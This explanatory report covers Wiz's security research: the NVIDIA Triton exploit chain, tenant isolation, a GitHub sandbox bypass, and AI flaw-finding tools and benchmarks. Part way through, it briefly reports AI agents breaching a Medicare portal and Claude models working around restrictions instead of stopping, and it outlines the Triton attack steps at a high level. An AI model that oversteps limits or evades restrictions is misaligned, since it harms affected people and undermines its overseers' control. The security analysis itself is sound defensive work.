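An inference server is software that receives requests, runs an AI model on them and returns the output. Companies use NVIDIA's inference server, Triton, to run models built with many different tools. The flaws in Triton put companies at risk even if they shared their machines with no other tenants, because anyone who could send requests to the server could attack it without logging in.

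Triton passes each request to a component suited to the model. Wiz's team studied the one for models written in Python, and other components also rely on it. It has two programs, one that manages requests and one that runs the model. They exchange data through shared memory, an area of the machine's memory that both can open by name. Anyone who could open that area could interfere with both programs, so its name had to stay secret.

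Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* sets out the attack in three steps:

1. The attacker sends an oversized request. Triton returns an error message that includes the secret name of the memory area.
2. The attacker gives that name to a public feature of Triton, which lets users place large inputs and outputs in shared memory to save time. Triton does not check whether the area belongs to the user or to Triton itself.
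3. The attacker can now read and change Triton's internal data through ordinary requests. By damaging that data or forging messages between the two programs, the attacker may be able to run any code on the server.

Wiz left out the details of the last step, and wrote that the chain "can potentially" give an attacker complete control. Childs reported that Wiz's team had tried to break into Triton at Pwn2Own on 15 May 2025 but did not get the attack working in time. Wiz sent the chain to NVIDIA the same day. The next day, Childs wrote, Ho Xuan Ninh and Tri Dang broke into Triton with a chain of four flaws and won $30,000.

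The two chains overlapped. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Triton Inference Server SharedMemoryManager Error Message Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) credits Ninh and Dang with finding the error message leak, which is also the first step in Wiz's chain. Their success on stage makes Wiz's account of the danger more believable because it showed that flaws in this part of Triton could lead to a real break-in.

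Ohfeld shares credit with Shustin at Wiz for finding the Triton flaws. Particle News' *NVIDIA Releases Triton Server Version 25.07 to Patch Critical Python Backend Flaws* names both as the finders. Wiz's *CVE-2025-23319*, an entry Wiz generated with AI, names only Shustin. The main post is on Ohfeld's author page, but the list under it also puts Shustin first and Ohfeld second, so Shustin may well have led the work.

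Wiz called the chain critical, but none of its three flaws has a critical score. CVE-2025-23319, which allows writing outside the intended memory, scores 8.1, and CVE-2025-23320, the leaking error message, scores 7.5, both of which count as high. BeyondMachines' *Vulnerability chain in NVIDIA Triton Inference Server enables complete AI server takeover* lists a medium score of 5.9 for CVE-2025-23334, which allows reading outside the intended memory.

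Wiz's label is compatible with the scores, because each score describes one flaw and Wiz was describing what an attacker could do with all three. A company that patches only flaws scoring 9 or more would not have acted on any of the three, but it would probably have fixed them anyway, because the same update also repaired two Triton flaws that scored 9.8. Trail of Bits, the security company that found those two, showed in *Uncovering memory corruption in NVIDIA Triton (as a new hire)* (2025) that an attacker could use them to crash the server, and cited Wiz's chain as a reason to think they could lead to worse.

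An attacker who controlled a Triton server could copy its models, which may have been expensive to train. The attacker could also read the data users send, such as personal or financial details, and change the answers they get back. For example, if a bank used the server to detect fraud, the attacker could make particular payments look harmless. The attacker could then use the server to attack the rest of the company's network.

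NVIDIA fixed the chain in version 25.07 on 4 August 2025 and also advises limiting the shared memory feature to authorised users. More Triton flaws have followed, including three with severity scores of 7.5 in March 2026.

No real attacks using NVIDIAScape or the Triton chain are publicly known, but the evidence is limited. Particle News reported in 2025 that there was no sign that anyone had exploited the Triton flaws. For NVIDIAScape, MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025) includes an assessment by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, that lists exploitation as "none". CISA made that assessment on 18 July 2025, the day after Wiz published the three-line exploit, so attackers had had little time to try it.

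## Which AI risks come first, and how AI now finds flaws

Ohfeld signed Wiz's NVIDIAScape post of July 2025 with Tzadik, Shustin, Ben-Sasson, Avrahami and Andres Riancho. The post ends with an argument about which AI risks to address first. Companies adopt new AI tools quickly, and those tools depend on ordinary software, which has flaws. NVIDIAScape was a good example, because an attacker needed to know how containers start but nothing about AI.

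The six researchers concluded that the most immediate risk to AI applications comes from the infrastructure underneath them. They told security teams to deal with these "old-school" infrastructure flaws before the futuristic, AI-based attacks that got more attention. In practice, that means finding out from the company's AI engineers which models and tools they use, and controlling where the models come from.

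This is advice to security teams about what to do now. The researchers did not discuss which AI risk could do the most harm in the long run, so someone who worries mainly about future systems could accept all of this advice.

### "Assume a vulnerability"

In the post, the researchers also repeated Wiz's advice not to rely on containers alone. They told designers to "assume a vulnerability", which means planning a service as if an attacker had already found a flaw in the part that customers use. They suggested virtual machines as the stronger barrier and referred readers to PEACH, Wiz's method for reviewing isolation boundaries.

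Wiz's *Introducing PEACH, a tenant isolation framework for cloud applications* explains that cloud providers had no shared vocabulary for isolation and no minimum standard. Some also said very little about their boundaries, so customers could not judge them. A PEACH review starts with the interface that customers use. Reviewers ask how complex it is, whether tenants share it, and what kind of boundary surrounds it. They then check how well the provider built that boundary, under five headings whose initials spell the name. Wiz tried the method on ChaosDB and found a gap under each heading:

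| Heading | Gap in Cosmos DB in 2021 |
| --- | --- |
| Privilege | A tenant's machine had access to a shared administrator certificate |
| Encryption | One shared key protected different tenants' database keys |
| Authentication | The service did not properly check a certificate |
| Connectivity | Firewall rules applied only inside the container, which could reach the management system |
| Hygiene | Unrelated certificates and keys lay within the tenant's reach |

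According to Wiz's *Improving Tenant Isolation*, a container is usually enough for a simple interface but not for a complex one, while a well-built virtual machine suits both. By this standard, a platform that runs customers' AI models needs virtual machines, because it lets customers run almost any code, which makes its interface about as complex as one can be.

But a virtual machine is not enough either. As far as Wiz could tell, the ChaosDB notebook's container ran inside one, and Ohfeld and Tzadik bypassed it using shared credentials and an open network route. PEACH lets providers weigh isolation against their budget and the sensitivity of the data, which is sensible but makes it hard to judge when a provider has done too little.

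### How the argument has held up

The premise that companies are adopting AI quickly seems sound. In August 2026, Wiz cited its own finding that 71% of organisations had at least one AI coding assistant. Gal Nagli, Wiz's head of offensive security, said in Calcalist's *Wiz's AI hacker hunter* that employees in marketing or data science now put chatbots online without understanding security, so a company's exposure can change overnight.

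Evidence that attackers target AI infrastructure has also grown. Read and McCarthy (2026), in *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*, counted nine such platforms that disclosed security incidents in October 2026, and soon added three more. The attacks led to "LLMjacking", in which intruders use AI models through someone else's account. Several of the companies had not said how the intruders got in, so the count doesn't show that ordinary software flaws caused the incidents.

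Read and McCarthy, who also work at Wiz, called the attacks "agentic", meaning that the attackers used AI agents, which are programs that carry out a series of steps on their own. That undermines the contrast in the 2025 post, because an AI-based attack can also be an attack on infrastructure.

Another objection is that AI agents have caused trouble without any attacker. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. In June, one of its agents breached an Australian Medicare data portal, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reports that Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, mostly by working around a restriction when they should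 have stopped.

Patching the software these agents ran on would not have changed their behavior. Isolating the agents could still have limited what they reached, since boundaries that contain hostile tenants can also work on misbehaving agents. The known damage was small. Australia's prime minister called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor, and Anthropic called the impact of its cases minimal.

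The theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 did far more damage and combined old and new weaknesses. Futurism reported that Binance's investigation found months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. Security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post, in *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, that the tool belonged to Binance and was the only new element. A company that had looked only for older kinds of flaws could have missed the risk from the AI tool.

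The 2025 argument is therefore still useful for deciding what to fix first, but it is a weaker explanation of where AI risk comes from, because models now cause some incidents themselves and attackers use them to carry out others.

The argument also suited Wiz's business, as did the company's warning a year later. When it announced new products at Black Hat, Wiz said that advanced AI models could find unknown flaws and combine them into attacks "at machine speed". AI had improved a great deal in between, so the change of emphasis was reasonable.

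### What Ohfeld has said personally

A team made the infrastructure argument, and the post doesn't indicate who wrote which part. Ohfeld's own comments to the press are narrower. When Gülen reported on the Triton flaws in August 2025, Ohfeld discussed only the danger, the update and the lack of evidence of real attacks.

None of these comments deals with alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), regulation or catastrophic risk. Neither do the posts on Wiz's author page for Ohfeld, which cover particular flaws, contests and tools. Ohfeld may well have opinions on these subjects, but the signed 2025 post comes closest to a general statement on AI risk in this published work.

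### How Atlas looks for flaws

By then the team had begun to use AI in its own research. In July 2026 Wiz introduced Atlas, an AI system that looks for unknown flaws in software, in a post that lists Ohfeld among its authors. Wiz's *Atlas* describes four stages:

1. Atlas maps the code. It works out where data from outsiders enters the program, where that data can travel, and which dangerous operations it could reach.
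2. Several AI agents search at the same time, each testing its own ideas about how an attack might work.
3. One agent argues that a suspected flaw is real and another argues that it isn't. A third weighs the evidence and decides.
4. Atlas installs the program in a test environment and tries to trigger the flaw. It reports only what it can demonstrate.

According to Wiz, the third stage did the most to reduce false alarms. False alarms are a serious problem because people now send companies AI-written reports of flaws that don't exist, hoping for a reward. Nagli said companies spend days filtering them out.

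In Atlas, an ordinary program moves the work from stage to stage, because the team found that models did narrow tasks very well but were unreliable when left to run a long investigation. Different stages use different models. The team tested every change, and some that experienced researchers expected to help had no effect or made the results worse.

Atlas found more than 200 previously unknown flaws in widely used open-source software, by Wiz's count. Wiz is withholding the details until the flaws are fixed, so outsiders can't yet judge how serious most of them are. The programs Atlas searched include the Linux kernel, Kubernetes and gVisor, which cloud providers use to build isolation boundaries. If many of the flaws are in those programs, that is a strong reason to assume these boundaries contain vulnerabilities.

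### The flaw at GitHub

An early version of Atlas helped find CVE-2026-3854, a flaw in GitHub, the website where many programmers store and share code. When someone uploads code, several of GitHub's internal programs handle it in turn and pass along a list of settings. Users can attach short notes to an upload. One program copied these notes into the list without removing the character that separates settings, so a user could add settings that the next program trusted.

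Wiz's *Securing GitHub* explains how the researchers used this to turn off a sandbox and run their own code on GitHub's servers. Any user could have done the same with a single upload. The servers stored many customers' code, and the account the researchers now controlled could read all of it. They found millions of entries belonging to other users, but tested their access only on their own accounts.

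The team had looked at GitHub's software before but given up because they had no source code, and reverse engineering so many programs by hand would have taken too long. AI tools made the work practical. People still played a large part, and GitHub's security chief, Alexis Wales, credited "skilled researchers who know how to ask the right questions".

It isn't clear how much of this was Ohfeld's work. The GitHub post ends by listing six team members, with Tzadik first and Ohfeld second, while the Atlas post credits one unnamed researcher. Wiz called the reward the biggest in GitHub's history, but GitHub's *Securing the git push pipeline* calls it "one of the highest".

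GitHub received the report on 4 March 2026 and repaired its website in less than two hours. It found no sign that anyone else had used the flaw. It had good reason to trust that result, because the attack forced its servers to run code that they never ran in normal use, and its logs recorded this only during Wiz's tests. Microsoft gave no comparable explanation for its finding that nobody had exploited CosmosEscape.

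The early version of Atlas also helped with CosmosEscape. Wiz wrote in July 2026 that the tool "assisted" the research, while its Atlas post gives the tool "a key role". In October, Tzadik, Ohfeld and colleagues credited AI in the title of their post on PHP. Every version of PHP released in the previous ten years had at least one of the flaws they described.

### What the rankings measure

Wiz announced that Atlas led CyberGym, a test from the University of California, Berkeley, with a score of 90.9%. The test contains 1,507 known flaws from 188 software projects. For each flaw, an AI system gets the code and a written description, and has to produce an input that triggers the flaw. When the test was new, the best systems in the paper *CyberGym* triggered only about 20% of the flaws.

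CyberGym's main limitation, which Wiz itself pointed out, is that it tests only whether a system can reproduce a flaw that somebody has already found and described. A researcher looking for a new flaw has no description and may not know whether there is anything to find. Wiz called reproduction "arguably easier" and said no public test fully measures discovery.

By mid-August, Atlas had fallen from first to fourth, behind systems from the Chinese company Sangfor, Fudan University and Microsoft, according to 江 (2026), in *复旦“白泽”跻身CyberGym榜单全球第二*. LiveNews.co.nz's *TrendAI™ Ranks First on CyberGym Agentic AI Security Benchmark* (2026) reports that the security company TrendAI then reached 97%. On 11 September, the Chinese company Ant Group took first place with 98.5%, according to 钛媒体's *蚂蚁集团AI安全实验室登顶CyberGym榜单，漏洞验证成功率98.5%*. The best systems now score too high for the test to distinguish between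 them.

Ohfeld is also a listed author of *Introducing AI Cyber Model Arena*, which announces Wiz's own test of AI. The test has 257 tasks in five categories: finding unknown flaws, recognising known types of flaw in code, and attacking web interfaces, websites and cloud accounts. The AI has no internet access and gets three attempts at each task, with only the best one counted. A program checks the answers, rather than another AI.

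The first results from Wiz's *The AI Offensive Security Benchmark* covered 25 combinations of a model and an agent, the software that lets a model use tools and act on the results. Thirteen of the 25 scored zero at finding unknown flaws. The same model's score could vary by more than 40 percentage points depending on the agent. Tencent (2026) found a smaller gap on CyberGym, where one model scored 84.0% in Tencent's own system and 68.7% in a general coding agent. Both results support Wiz's claim that the system around a model matters a great deal, although both companies build such systems.

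Scores in the Arena have since risen sharply. An updated table in Wiz's *Cyber Model Arena* had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 first with 47.6%. By November 2026, the Arena had grown to 327 tasks and Google's Gemini 4 Argon led with 77.2%. Google owns Wiz, so outside confirmation would be useful, though automatic scoring leaves less room for favouritism. The current version has only four categories and no longer includes the search for unknown flaws, which Wiz considers the hardest ability to measure.

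Results from other tests of AI without hints are mixed. BB Arena (2026) gives models 100 web systems to break into, with no source code and no description of the flaws. In late November the top-scoring model, Claude Opus 5, solved 22. The test did not include Anthropic's more capable Fable models, so the best available AI would probably do better. A week later, Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest simulated network that the UK's AI Security Institute had built.

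### Who gains when flaws are cheap to find

Nagli and Raaz Herzberg, Wiz's marketing chief, told Calcalist that defenders may now have the advantage. AI works better with more information, and a company knows far more about its own systems than an intruder does. It can search its code for flaws before release and again as the code changes. Wiz has a commercial interest in this argument, since it sells tools for this work and plans to add Atlas to its code-scanning product. But the GitHub case gives the argument some support, because researchers used AI to find a serious flaw and GitHub repaired its website before anyone else exploited it.

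Attackers can use the same methods cheaply. Fudan's system ran all of CyberGym for less than 5,000 yuan (roughly $700), or about 50 cents for each flaw it reproduced, using a single model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CyberGym tests whether a system can produce a working attack on a flaw that someone else has described, which is often what attackers want. According to the introduction to Software Engineering Daily's *Security in the Age of Instant Exploits* (2026), an interview with Wiz's Alon Schindel, AI models can now turn a public report into a working attack almost instantly.

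Unit 42, whose parent company competes with Wiz, ran a much larger automated search. Unit 42's *The Frontier AI Vulnerability Burst* reports 14,090 confirmed flaws in 3,915 open-source projects after two months. Only 85 matched flaws in public records. Unit 42 took these matches as a sign that others, probably including attackers, were running similar searches.

The small overlap may be more worrying than the matches. Public records may understate the overlap because they leave out flaws that other teams are still keeping private, but Unit 42 saw a similar pattern when it compared models on the same 14 projects. The most productive model found 235 flaws, 185 of which no other model found. A company could fix everything its own AI finds and still be vulnerable to an attacker who uses a different model.

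After finding a flaw, defenders still have to repair it, and AI is less dependable at this than the rankings might suggest. *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes research showing that AI-written repairs can stop a program from crashing without removing the flaw, and that tests often miss this. The volunteers who maintain much open-source software must also check a growing number of reports of flaws.

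Then everyone who runs the software has to install the fix. Unit 42 put the industry average for this at 55 days, a figure that helps its parent company sell a product for blocking attacks in the meantime. On 10 March 2026, GitHub released a fix for companies that run its software on their own machines. When Wiz published the flaw seven weeks later, it estimated that 88% of those companies' installations were still vulnerable.

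Managed services are therefore likely to benefit most as flaws become easier to find, since one provider can repair the software for all its customers at once. Companies that run their own copies of AI software such as Triton have less time than before to install a repair, because attackers can study it to learn what it fixed. Unit 42 warned that attackers don't need the newest AI models to do this.
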